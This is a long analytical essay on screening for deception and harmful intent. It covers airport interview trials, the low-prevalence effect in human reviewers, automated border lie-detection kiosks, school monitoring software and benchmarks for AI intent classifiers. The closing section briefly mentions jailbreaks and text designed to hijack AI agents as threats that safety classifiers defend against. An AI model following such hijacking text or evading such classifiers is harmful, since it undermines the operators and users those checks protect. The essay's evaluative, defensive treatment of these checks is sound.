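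According to Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, the two psychologists randomly assigned 79 of 162 security agents to learn a new method, controlled cognitive engagement (CCE). These agents trained for a week in the classroom and a week on the job, and all but two passed. The other 83 kept using the standard interview. The trial took place at seven airports according to Bower, but eight according to the University of Wolverhampton's *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful* (2014).

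Over eight months, 204 mock passengers tried to get past the agents. Dando explains in The Conversation's *Airport security measures aren't good enough* that each had a valid ticket, an itinerary, a record in the airline's database and a false cover story. They had a week to prepare, and arrived with passports and suitcases. They received £60 for taking part and another £60 if they got through. Only about one mock passenger was sent through for every 1,000 real ones, and nothing identified them to the agents. In the 2011 SPOT study, by contrast, officers knew how each passenger had been selected.

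CCE agents caught 66% of the mock passengers. Agents who looked for suspicious signs caught less than 5%, or 3% by some accounts. Even if each method was tested on only half of the 204 mock passengers, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Accounts of the false positive rate differ. Bower reports that agents judged a fraction of 1% of real passengers to be deceptive with either method. Pacific Standard's *To Find Suspicious Travelers, Try Talking to Them* gives about 3% for both methods, among real passengers who afterwards agreed to take part in the study. If 3% is right, agents looking for suspicious signs were hardly more likely to flag a mock passenger than a real one. CCE would have a likelihood ratio of about 22, but with one mock passenger per 1,000, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 12% would be correct.

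### What the questions test

A CCE interview lasts about three minutes and has three stages. The agent first chats with the passenger to put them at ease and see how they normally behave. The agent next asks open, unpredictable questions about the passenger's life and plans, which commit them to one version of the facts. The agent then tests that version by asking about something the passenger should know if it is true. In Bower's example, the agent might ask a passenger who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. After three rounds, the agent either clears the passenger or selects them for further screening.

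A CCE agent has to decide whether someone with the passenger's supposed history would give this answer, rather than whether the passenger looks like a liar, as an agent looking for suspicious signs must. A shy but honest graduate may blush and stammer while describing the bus route but will still describe it correctly.

The passenger therefore has to do most of the talking. Dando and Ormerod compared recordings of 120 real passengers at Heathrow, 60 interviewed with each method:

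| Average per interview | CCE | Suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the agent | 10 | 27 |
| Words from the passenger | 203 | 26 |
| Separate pieces of information revealed | 18 | 1 |

An agent with only one piece of information has almost nothing to test. One passenger said after the standard interview, "I could have been lying and how would he know". The CCE passengers also enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.5 out of 5 on average compared with 3.1, although some found the personal questions odd.

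Agents can also spoil a test by supplying the answer. In a 2008 study of airport screening, the psychologists Ormerod and Dando recorded an agent asking a student what his father did. The student said that his father had goods and moved them around. The agent suggested "import and export", and the student agreed. Ormerod and Dando concluded that agents should avoid "over-resolving" their suspicions.

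CCE agents also watch for a change in demeanour when the questions get harder. The trial tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from checking the facts. The psychologist Mark Frank pointed out to Bower that audio recordings can't show whether nonverbal behaviour helped agents detect the mock passengers. The trial also had no group that received two weeks of bogus training, so enthusiasm for a new method may have contributed, though it is unlikely to have raised detection from under 5% to 66% by itself.

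### Would it catch an attacker?

The mock passengers risked losing £60. Frank notes that they were in no danger of arrest or public disgrace, so they may have shown fewer signs of fear than a real attacker would. This objection applies mainly to the comparison with suspicious signs, because someone who has never been to Oxford won't know the bus route whether or not they are frightened.

A more serious problem is that the mock passengers had false backgrounds, and CCE tests passengers by asking about their backgrounds. An attacker can travel under their own name, tell the truth about their job and university, and lie only about the purpose of the trip. Dando and Ormerod treat a deceptive passenger as a security threat, but the trial measured only the detection of deception.

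It also matters who invented the cover stories, because a liar who has to learn a stranger's life will probably have more gaps in their knowledge than one who makes small changes to their own. Bower and The Conversation say that the researchers supplied the stories, while Ormerod and Dando's 2015 slides call the deceptions "participant-generated".

One liar per 1,000 passengers is a much more realistic base rate than the 50% used in most laboratory studies, but it is still far too high for terrorism. GAO estimates that 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints at SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. At one per 1,000, 1.3 million of them would have been attackers. If there had been 13 attackers, and the screen had a likelihood ratio of 22, about one in every 4.5 million flags would have been correct.

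Interviewing all 1.3 billion passengers for three minutes each would also have taken roughly 19,000 full-time officers, compared with the 3,000 who worked on SPOT. CCE added little cost in the trial because agents already had to interview everyone on those flights.

Dando and Ormerod suggest using CCE at check-in to decide who gets lighter security checks later. That would be risky, because about a third of the mock passengers passed the interview, and a liar who passed would then be treated as a trusted passenger. The National Research Council feared that agencies would place the same trust in people who passed a polygraph test.

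Ormerod and Dando developed CCE and market it through a company, so independent replication is especially important. No independent replication of the airport trial seems to have been published. Agents had used the method on more than three million passengers by 2015, and the University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder* lists later training for Emirates staff in Dubai and air marshals in Romania. Adoption on this scale shows that the method is practical, but nobody knows how many of the screened passengers were lying.

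Laboratory results are mixed. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) found that unexpected questions did not raise interviewers' accuracy above chance. *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) combined studies of related techniques and found 76% accuracy when judges knew which cues to look for, but 52% when they didn't. It also found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (2019), people hiding criminal plans gave accounts as plausible and detailed as those of truth-tellers. The 66% is therefore good evidence that trained agents can expose a false background, but much weaker evidence that they can expose a hidden plan.

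### When matching removed the advantage

A smaller airport study, described in GAO's 2013 audit, shows how behavioural screening can seem to work when it doesn't. In 2010, researchers studied a programme similar to SPOT in another country. They first compared passengers whom officers had selected for their behaviour with passengers selected at random. Airport security officials were more likely to want to question those selected for their behaviour further, which seemed to support the programme.

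But the two groups also differed significantly in their physical attributes. In a second phase, the researchers therefore compared the behaviourally selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes. This time officials followed up both groups at the same rate. The researchers concluded that the earlier difference "was more the result of profiling" than of reading behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that officials question 20% of the young men they meet but only 5% of other passengers. Young men make up 80% of the people selected for their behaviour and 20% of those selected at random. Officials will question 17% of the first group and 8% of the second, so behavioural selection seems to work twice as well. If the comparison group is also 80% young men, officials will question 17% of each group. The advantage disappears because the officers' reading of behaviour contributed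 nothing beyond their preference for young men.

The airport study measured whether people were questioned further, not whether a crime was discovered. So the first phase may have shown only that two sets of officials found the same kinds of people suspicious. In a similar case, an agent stopped the student in Ormerod and Dando's 2008 study because he thought the student might be Korean, which mattered because of an interest in nuclear proliferation. The student was Chinese, but his passport was the same colour as a Korean one.

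This kind of profiling can be unintentional. GAO cites a review which found that behaviour natural to one ethnic group can look suspicious to members of another, so an officer could sincerely follow a list of behaviours and still select mostly foreigners.

The study may have been too small to detect a modest advantage, and GAO doesn't say which physical attributes the researchers matched. Its design is still worth copying. An AI company could compare flagged accounts with unflagged ones that match them in language, dialect and topic. Reviewers would judge the intent behind both without knowing which accounts the classifier had flagged. If they found equally worrying intent in both groups, the classifier would probably be responding to how people write or what they write about.

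### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity also affects how well people check what a screen flags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

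Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people mainly start to demand more evidence before they report a target, rather than become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. They therefore miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. According to a leading theory, people decide separately when to stop looking, which can also cause misses.

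Demanding more evidence for something rare keeps the total number of errors down, but it is dangerous when the target is a bomb.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and TSA officers. The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts a series of experiments in which Wolfe and other colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and slowing down their responses. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

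CCE agents did not seem to have the same problem. Although mock passengers were very rare, the agents detected 63% of them in one round of tests and 74% in another five months later, according to Ormerod and Dando's slides. Perhaps having to question every passenger made it harder to stop looking too soon.

### Why people may also see too many

Rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to categorise a long series of items, shown one at a time. One experiment used dots ranging from purple to blue, and another used faces ranging from harmless to threatening. When the researchers made blue dots or threatening faces scarcer partway through, people began to count purplish dots as blue and fairly neutral faces as threatening. The same happened with research proposals when unethical ones became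 rare.

Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. A content reviewer who saw fewer and fewer real threats might similarly start treating angry jokes as threats, and so keep finding about as many as before.

Whether people become stricter or looser as targets become rare seems to depend largely on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which people widened a category as it became rare if nobody told them whether they were right, but narrowed it if they received feedback. A person who repeatedly learns that "no target" was correct comes to expect no target. Without feedback, a long run of negative answers may make people wonder whether their standard is too high.

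The tendency to see too many targets when they are rare is less reliable than the tendency to become more cautious about reporting them. Wolfe later found only a weak version of the first tendency when people classified skin lesions. In studies where people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells, removing feedback prevented the usual increase in caution but did not reliably make people see too many targets. Misleading feedback can have a stronger effect. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram task, the participants became too ready to report cancer.

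### Testing the people who review AI flags

These experiments used dots, faces and medical images, so applying their results to reviewers who read chat logs is an extrapolation. But these reviewers also look for something rare, and some read months of messages, which gives them many chances to stop too early.

They also get patchy feedback. A reviewer who dismisses a flag will usually never learn whether the user was dangerous, which might encourage a looser standard. If the company tells reviewers about every ban it reverses on appeal, they hear mainly about their false alarms and may become stricter. After a publicised attack by someone a colleague had cleared, they may flag almost anything. The standards of two teams at the same company could easily move in opposite directions.

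The effect could be large. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which a classifier flags 900 accounts belonging to people planning violence and about 100,000 others, and human reviewers then check them. Under the standard bell-curve assumptions, the reviewers are equally good at telling the two groups apart in every row, and only the amount of evidence they demand changes from row to row.

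| Reviewers' standard | Planners kept | Innocent accounts kept | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Stricter | about 480 | about 100 | 83% |
| Looser | about 840 | about 5,000 | 14% |

A manager who saw only the last column would congratulate the strict reviewers, even though they had cleared about 240 more planners than before. Nobody would notice these misses, because the company doesn't investigate accounts its reviewers clear.

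*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes threat image projection, a method airports use to measure how often baggage screeners miss weapons. Software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. An AI company could similarly add seeded test cases, which are invented accounts whose correct verdict it already knows, to its reviewers' queue. Like mock passengers, these would reveal misses that ordinary records can't.

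The company would need harmless seeds as well as dangerous ones, since a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every dangerous seed. The harmless ones should resemble cases that are hard to judge, such as a novelist's notes for a murder. Some seeds should be borderline, because a widening standard would show there first. Even if nobody knows the right verdict on a borderline case, the company can show reviewers equivalent cases in January and June and see whether their verdicts change. This would measure drift in the reviewers' standard, but not whether the standard was correct in either month.

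Measuring one reviewer's catch rate precisely takes a long time. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous seeds in the long run could easily score from 65% to 95% on a batch of 20. With 200 seeds, the range narrows to about 74% to 86%. At ten minutes per flag and one dangerous seed in every 50 flags, a reviewer would see about one a day, so 200 would take most of a working year. Ten reviewers would get through 200 in a month, but their average could stay the same even if one had become much stricter and another much looser.

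Seeds can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If about 1% of flags were right, adding one seed to every 50 flags would triple the share of dangerous cases. Reviewers might become more alert, or learn to recognise the invented accounts by their style and take care only with those. Telling reviewers how they did on each seed might help them catch more real cases, but Wolfe's experiments suggest that false alarms would rise too.

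Planted targets can't be relied on to make reviewers better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. An AI company might do better to have a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed flags, and use planted targets to measure how much both reviewers miss.

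## Machines that read faces, voices and writing

Human screeners are inconsistent. SPOT officers varied widely in how many passengers they referred, and an interviewer's mood can change how a traveller behaves. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, give this inconsistency as a reason to let a machine conduct the interview, since it asks everyone the same questions in the same way and doesn't tire.

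That should improve reliability, but it doesn't guarantee validity. A camera can measure a blink more precisely than an officer can, but this helps only if blinking is related to lying, and laboratory studies have found few cues that are. Supporters of automation hope that a machine can combine dozens of weak cues that no officer could follow at once. Three government-funded projects have tried to do this at borders and airports.

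### Future Attribute Screening Technology

DHS began one of these projects as Project Hostile Intent and later renamed it Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). Techdirt (2008) suggests the first name sounded too ominous. The project aimed to detect malicious intent from a distance, without anyone having to question the passenger.

*Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts* (Davis, Perry and colleagues, 2013), a report for the US Navy by the research institute RAND, reviews the science behind such projects. It lists the sensors that DHS set out to evaluate for FAST, including a remote monitor for heartbeat and breathing, an eye tracker, thermal cameras to record the heat of the face, and pheromone detectors. The list also includes video and audio equipment to capture expressions, movements and the pitch of the voice.

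In 2008, a DHS spokesman reported that a machine had detected malicious intent with 78% accuracy and deception with 80%. It was tested on 140 volunteers, some of whom had been told to act suspiciously, and was meant to pick those people out, according to *Homeland Security Department Testing "Pre-Crime" Detector*, Slashdot user holy_calamity's summary of a *New Scientist* article. A real attacker would try not to look suspicious, so the sensors may have detected little more than acting.

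In These Times' *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* uses documents that DHS had to release to describe a preliminary test from the same year. The researchers assigned each volunteer to one of three groups: no malicious intent, malicious intent without a device, or malicious intent with a "disruptive device" to smuggle past the sensors. If the groups were the same size, a machine that flagged everybody would have been 67% accurate. An accuracy of 78% therefore means little without each group's size and error rate.

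In *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.*, Weinberger reported that DHS was claiming about 70% accuracy in the laboratory by 2011. DHS had also finished a first round of field tests at a large venue that was not an airport, but said it was still analysing the results. Two years later, RAND found no public results.

Thomas Ormerod, the psychologist who co-developed the CCE interview, told Weinberger that he was encouraged to see DHS gather evidence before committing to a policy. TSA had done the reverse with SPOT. But Ormerod doubted that role-players behave like terrorists, and pointed out that an iris scan or fingerprint check is enough to raise most legitimate travellers' heart rates.

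It isn't clear which bodily state the sensors should detect. RAND found that experts and earlier reviews described two opposite signs of an imminent attack, sweating nervousness and intense calm. A machine that flagged both would also flag anxious flyers and passengers who had taken a sedative.

RAND also judged the coding of microexpressions (very brief facial expressions) unsuitable for live use at checkpoints, because analysts needed hours to code a few seconds of video. Computers have since become much faster at this kind of work, but the link between microexpressions and deception is also in doubt. RAND called it "well evidenced", which is hard to reconcile with the failure of microexpression training in the trial by Jordan and colleagues.

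### AVATAR

AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) is a kiosk with an animated face that interviews travellers while sensors record their behaviour. One of its developers told Security Today (2011) that it had been about 89% accurate in the laboratory. In a trial in Warsaw, half of a group of EU border guards packed mock bombs into suitcases. The kiosk flagged every guard who had packed a bomb and some who had not.

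Elkins and colleagues ran a later trial with 37 border guards, each of whom received a visa document to show the kiosk. They chose four guards who were especially confident in their ability to lie, and gave them documents with a false date of birth. These impostors had to get past the kiosk, supposedly to plant a bomb at a reception. The day before, the researchers told them to check the document and note the error.

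The kiosk measured voices with a microphone and gaze with an infrared eye tracker. The impostors' voice quality dropped further during the interview than the other guards' did, and they looked at the date of birth for about twice as long. A rule combining these two measurements flagged all four impostors and two of the 33 innocent guards. Elkins and colleagues put the overall accuracy at 94.47%.

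Clearing everyone would have been 89% accurate. Four impostors are also far too few to measure sensitivity, since a machine that catches only half of impostors would catch all four about 6% of the time. The rule used the only two of eight measurements that differed significantly between the groups, and Elkins and colleagues do not report testing it on anyone else.

Another problem with the eye-tracking result is that every innocent guard had a correct document, so the long looks may have come from noticing an error rather than from hiding one. An honest traveller might also stare at a misprint in their visa.

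In Ottawa, 82 volunteers took part in a mock customs interview, and half of them carried a package of pretend drugs. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) says that eye tracking worked best in this case, because the smugglers avoided looking at a picture of drugs on the screen. The impostors in the first trial had looked longer at the incriminating detail, so a rule learned from them could have cleared the smugglers. Elkins, who worked on both trials, accepts that different situations call for different measurements.

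#### Real applicants at the Mexican border

Two trials at Nogales, Arizona, in 2011 and 2012 used real travellers. Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues report in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants* that the kiosk interviewed 258 people applying for faster border crossings. It analysed only their voices, comparing each answer with the speaker's normal voice so that general nervousness would not count against them.

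The kiosk flagged 34% of answers in the first trial and 39% in the second, or about five answers per applicant. These applicants had already passed background checks, and officers rarely rejected anyone at the interview stage. The trials were meant to test whether the kiosk could conduct an interview, so nobody checked whether the flagged answers were false, and the results provide no evidence that it could detect lies.

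Comparing people with their own baseline is sensible, but it doesn't help an honest person who tenses up at one particular question, such as whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Other questions confused people: women who had changed their surname on marriage didn't know how to answer when asked about using other names, and a Mexican citizen asked whether the United States counted as a foreign country.

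The officers didn't always use the results either. Some did not know that the kiosk came with a tablet showing its flags, and one thought "voice quality" meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. The effect of a machine that only advises people depends on how they interpret its advice.

AVATAR's researchers later claimed a success rate of 60% to 75%, according to Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*. Canada's border agency decided against a field test because of "significant limitations" in both the experiment and the technology, as Airport Benchmarking's *AI lie detector developed for airport security* reports.

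### iBorderCtrl

The EU funded a similar project, iBorderCtrl, between 2016 and 2019. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions through a webcam before their journey, and software would estimate whether they were lying. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test with 32 volunteers.

Each volunteer packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. The 15 truth-tellers used their own identities and packed harmless items. The 17 liars received a false identity and a short life history, and an accomplice of the researchers put a forbidden item in their luggage. The item might be seeds, soap powder standing in for drugs, or a test tube supposedly containing an infectious disease.

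The software worked in four steps:

1. It located the face and eyes in each frame of video.
2. It recorded tiny changes, such as an eye going from open to half closed, and summarised 38 streams of such data in one-second snippets, taken by sliding a window along the video.
3. A neural network scored each snippet from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive).
4. The software averaged the scores for each answer. It labelled the answer deceptive at 0.05 or above, truthful at −0.05 or below, and unknown in between.

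In the first analysis, the network classified about 97% of the snippets correctly. But the researchers had split about 86,600 snippets into training and test data without keeping each person's snippets together, so the test data included people who were also in the training data. The network could score well by learning how each of the 32 people held their head or blinked, without learning anything about lying in general.

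O'Shea and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a better test. They left out one truth-teller and one liar, trained the network on the other 30 people, and repeated this nine times with different pairs. Average accuracy fell to 76% for truth-tellers and 74% for liars. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% for one liar to 100% for several people.

Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers adjusted the cut-offs by hand using data from the same experiment. Women also made up seven of the 17 liars but only three of the 15 truth-tellers, so classifying every woman as a liar and every man as honest would have been correct for 19 of the 32 participants (59%). O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance, and a similar one in ethnicity, might have affected the results.

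They also see it as an advantage that the network does not depend on any psychologist's theory about what a gesture means. It can find patterns that the theories missed, but it can just as easily pick up an accidental difference between the groups, and without a theory that mistake is harder to notice.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) criticise iBorderCtrl's reliance on "biomarkers of deceit", and Minkin and Brandner's *Borderline decisions?* argues that its use of automatic deception detection lacks justification. Outsiders had trouble examining the case for the technology. According to The Intercept (2019), campaigners who asked for the project's documents received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out.

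### Why reported accuracy tends to shrink

Counting video snippets can make a deception study look much larger than it is. iBorderCtrl's 86,600 snippets came from only 32 people, and neighbouring snippets of the same face contain almost the same information. Border software has to work on new travellers, so researchers should test it on people who do not appear in the training data.

Leaving people out of the training data is still a fairly easy test, because the new people sit in the same room and answer the same questions. RAND notes that researchers can build accurate systems with even lighting, a quiet room and a camera at a fixed distance, but that real checkpoints are much messier. The opposite eye movements in the two AVATAR trials suggest that even a small change in the task can change what a cue means. A convincing test would try a finished system, with its cut-offs fixed, in a different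 place and on a different kind of lie.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of lies in the test data. O'Shea and colleagues mention a 2016 competition to detect lies in recorded speech, where 24% of the test recordings were deceptive. A program that labelled every recording truthful would have been 76% accurate. The organisers sensibly averaged the accuracy on lies and on truths instead, which gives such a program only 50%. The entries that O'Shea and colleagues looked at scored about 67%.

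The table shows what the reported accuracies would mean if one traveller in 1,000 were lying. For FAST and the later AVATAR claim, it assumes equal accuracy on the guilty and the innocent, because separate figures were not reported for either.

| Judge or system | Reported accuracy | Correct flags per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| People in laboratory studies | 54% | 1.2 |
| AVATAR, later claim | 60–75% | 1.5–3 |
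| FAST, 2011 claim | about 70% | 2.3 |
| iBorderCtrl, people it had not seen | about 75% | 3 |
| FAST, 2008 claim | 78% | 3.5 |
| AVATAR, trial with four impostors | 94% | 16 |

If these claims are right, the machines do better than human judges, but almost all of the machines' flags would still be wrong. The highest figure also comes from the trial with only four guilty people.

All of the accuracy figures for the machines come from staged tests. Researchers know who was told to lie in these tests, but being told to lie is different from wanting to do harm. At Nogales the travellers were real, but nobody knew which of them were lying. Automation doesn't remove this difficulty, and a network trained on staged lies may only learn to recognise people who are acting.

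### The same mistake everywhere

A large benefit of consistency is that an agency can run two versions of a program on the same recordings and see exactly which verdicts change, which it could never do with 3,000 officers. If it finds a fault, it can correct every kiosk at once.

Until then, however, every kiosk makes the same mistakes. One officer in ten might suspect a traveller with drooping eyelids, but the software would flag that traveller at every border. An attacker who learns how to get past one kiosk can probably get past the rest. Davis and colleagues call such countermeasures "a big problem" and complain that much of the research ignores them.

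Software can also make more mistakes than a human team in the same time because it can screen more people. iBorderCtrl's software misjudged about a quarter of truth-tellers' behaviour, although it may have classed some of this as "unknown" rather than deceptive. If it flagged 20% of innocent people, screening a million of them would produce 200,000 false flags.

Davis and colleagues conclude that methods of observing behaviour are usually too unreliable to use alone, and recommend combining different types of information gathered over time. This is good advice if the types are really different, but a voice sensor and a heart monitor may both respond to the same fear of flying.

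### Language models as lie detectors

A language model that reads transcripts has the same shortage of cues as a system that uses a camera or microphone. The older Google model that Markowitz and Levine tested scored, at its best, less than four points above the human average in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. The two figures come from different studies, so the gap doesn't show that the model was better. Today's models are much more capable and may be better at noticing contradictions or checking facts, but they can't find signs of falsehood in a short, plausible statement that contains none.

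A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model tends to call too many statements lies or too few. In an invented example, one model calls 90% of lies and 75% of true statements lies, while another calls only 20% of lies and 5% of true statements lies. On a test where half the statements are lies, both models are 57.5% accurate. The first has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and would accuse most honest people. The second has a likelihood ratio of 4 but misses four in five lies. A company that wanted to use a language model to detect lies would need to know both error rates, and to check them again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

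Text has an advantage when it states a plan openly, because the reader no longer has to infer everything from style. RAND compared six methods, including polygraphs, facial expressions and voice stress, and judged that only the content of speech or writing might serve as a basis for arrest or conviction. This supports reading what people say, including any threats, rather than judging how honest they sound. Classifiers for requests to AI models mostly work this way.

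### What pupils type at school

Schools have used software for years to look for danger in pupils' ordinary writing, and this is the closest working precedent for AI services. One vendor, Gaggle, scans pupils' school accounts for signs of problems such as self-harm, violence and nudity, and alerts school staff.

The Associated Press obtained records of these alerts from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to Fortune's version of the investigation (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Pupils in one photography class were called to the principal's office because the software had flagged possible nudity.

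If officials dismissed two-thirds of 1,200 alerts, about 400 remained. That is a far better rate than at the airports, where fewer than 1% of SPOT searches led to an arrest, but the two measures are very different. School staff only had to decide that an alert deserved some attention, and the problems Gaggle looks for are much more common among teenagers than terrorism is among passengers. The district's total also doesn't separate out alerts about violence, so we can't use it to judge how far to trust an alert about a planned attack.

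Homework is a predictable source of false alarms. A pupil writing about *Romeo and Juliet* has to mention suicide, and a history essay may describe a massacre in detail. Software could use the name of the assignment or the text of the set book to rule out many of these false alarms. An AI service has the same problem when pupils ask its chatbot for help, but it may not have the teacher's instructions.

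#### What the software missed

The alerts can't show how many pupils in trouble the software missed. Student journalists at Lawrence High School tested for this with messages about self-harm, which Gaggle failed to detect, according to *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. The students also found that it had wrongly flagged artwork as child pornography.

The test messages served the same purpose as the mock passengers in the CCE trial, but a few messages can show only that the software misses some cases, not how many. Making the software more sensitive would probably catch more of these cases but would also flag more homework. The mistake about the artwork may have a separate cause, since judging images is a different task from judging text.

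#### Does it save lives?

Companies in this industry claim that their products have saved thousands of pupils' lives. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which has brought a lawsuit over school surveillance, cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research has confirmed that the products work. The companies usually keep secret how many alerts their products send and how accurate those alerts are. The figures for Lawrence are public because the district had recorded what happened to its alerts and had to release the records.

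Some of the 400 or so remaining alerts may well have led an adult to help a pupil in serious distress, and even one such case matters a great deal. But a conversation with a counsellor is a proxy outcome, and it doesn't show that the pupil would otherwise have died. Researchers could test the software better by introducing it at randomly chosen schools first and comparing them with schools still waiting for it. Suicides are rare, so they would need a very large number of schools to detect an effect on deaths, but they could also measure more common outcomes such as hospital treatment for self-harm.

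The study would have to count harms too. A Center for Democracy & Technology report, cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that monitoring had revealed private details about pupils' sexuality and flagged or blocked content about race. In Lawrence, the software let school leaders see the student journalists' work before publication. The district told the journalists in April 2024 that it would exempt them but kept monitoring them, according to *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. Nine current and former students later sued. Their complaint describes "drag-net searches" of all pupils without suspicion of wrongdoing, the Lawrence Journal-World reports.

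A school can check an alert better than an AI company can. Staff know who wrote the message, can ask the teacher whether it was part of an assignment, and can talk to the pupil the same day. This gives them evidence the software didn't have. An AI company that receives the same alert may have only an email address and more of the user's writing.

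## Benchmark tests of AI intent classifiers

An intent classifier typically scores a text for how harmful or malicious it seems, and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. Developers test classifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of texts labelled with the correct answers. A high benchmark score shows that a classifier reproduces those answers, but whether it can also recognise dangerous users depends on where the answers came from.

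### How developers build an intent classifier

A classifier can use only the information its developer gives it. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A classifier given only this message, and not the fact that the phrase is a song title, may flag it as unsafe.

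Classifiers can work better when they read the model's replies as well as the user's messages. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that did this and more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) by human testers, but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computing power needed, Anthropic made it the second stage of a screen, after a less demanding classifier that can tolerate more false positives. An account's full history might reveal even more, but none of the three classifiers described below reads it.

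The developer also decides which verdicts the classifier can give. Many classifiers have only two, safe and harmful. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses four for requests to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email. A benign request fits the agent's job. An out-of-scope request is innocent but falls outside that job, like asking a travel planner for legal advice. An abusive request deliberately tries to use the agent for something else, and a malicious one has an explicit attack as its goal, such as stealing data. This is a computer-security meaning of "malicious", so a prankster who tries to override an agent's instructions would count as malicious even if nobody could be seriously hurt.

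Next, the developer needs labelled examples for the classifier to learn from. Guo and colleagues take labels from users who report problems and from staff who review flagged requests. They suggest accepting an example only if a minimum number of labels all agree. This keeps mistakes out but excludes the disputed requests that a classifier could learn most from.

Finally, the developer sets the cut-off. Anthropic describes adding a "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so it deliberately accepted some of the model's false positives.

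### What three recent designs add

*Paved with True Intents* tested whether a classifier does better if it has to state the user's aim before giving a verdict. The study used prompts from an existing labelled collection that were hard for a group of three classifiers to judge, with an estimated chance of harm between 35% and 65%. Six students wrote one sentence about the user's aim in each prompt and rated how harmful the prompt was, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

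The researchers then used these annotations to train models in several ways. The most successful method rewarded a model only if its verdict was right, and gave a larger reward the better its description of the aim matched the student's. This model averaged an F1 of 0.836 on five other benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect score. A model trained the same way but without a reward for the description scored 0.818. The best existing safety classifier scored 0.809, and GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model without special training, scored 0.815.

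Stating the aim helps only modestly. Some models described a harmless aim correctly but still classified the request as harmful, apparently because it contained an alarming word.

Guo and colleagues instead have the classifier compare each request with the most similar labelled examples, which the program looks up in a growing collection. Staff can therefore teach it about a new song title by adding examples, without retraining it. But if a user says they don't like the colour black, the program might retrieve a racist sentence with almost the same words, so the researchers also trained the classifier on misleading examples.

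Their smaller version is about one forty-seventh the size of WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, but reached 98.5% of WildGuard's performance across ten benchmarks. The smaller version takes less than six milliseconds per request, which matters for a service that checks every message. But its scores ranged from 0.64 on one benchmark to 0.99 on another, so its average doesn't reliably predict how well it would do on a particular company's traffic.

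Copty and colleagues at Microsoft give the classifier a description of the agent's purpose. A security agent might routinely analyse text designed to hijack an AI, but a travel planner should not follow the instructions in that text. Their system condenses an organisation's policies and the agent's role and settings into a profile, and a language model assesses each interaction against that profile.

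| What the classifier received | F1, malicious against non-malicious |
|---|---|
| The interaction and the profile | 72% |
| The interaction and the original policies and settings | 50% |
| The interaction alone | 41% |
| The interaction alone, read by PIGuard, an existing attack detector | 36.8% |

Organising the information helped much more than supplying it. The weakest results are worse than they look, because a program that flagged all 887 test interactions as malicious, when only 185 were, would have scored 34.5%.

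The profile helped most with out-of-scope requests, for which F1 rose from 8% to 76%. Without a profile, the model misclassified most of them as benign. A description of the agent's job was likely to help with this, because these requests are, by definition, outside that job. A general-purpose chatbot has no narrow job, so a profile may help it much less.

### Whose reading the label records

The labels in most benchmarks, including *OpenSafeIntent*, record how an annotator or a model interpreted the text. A classifier's score therefore measures how often its output matches that interpretation, regardless of what the user intended.

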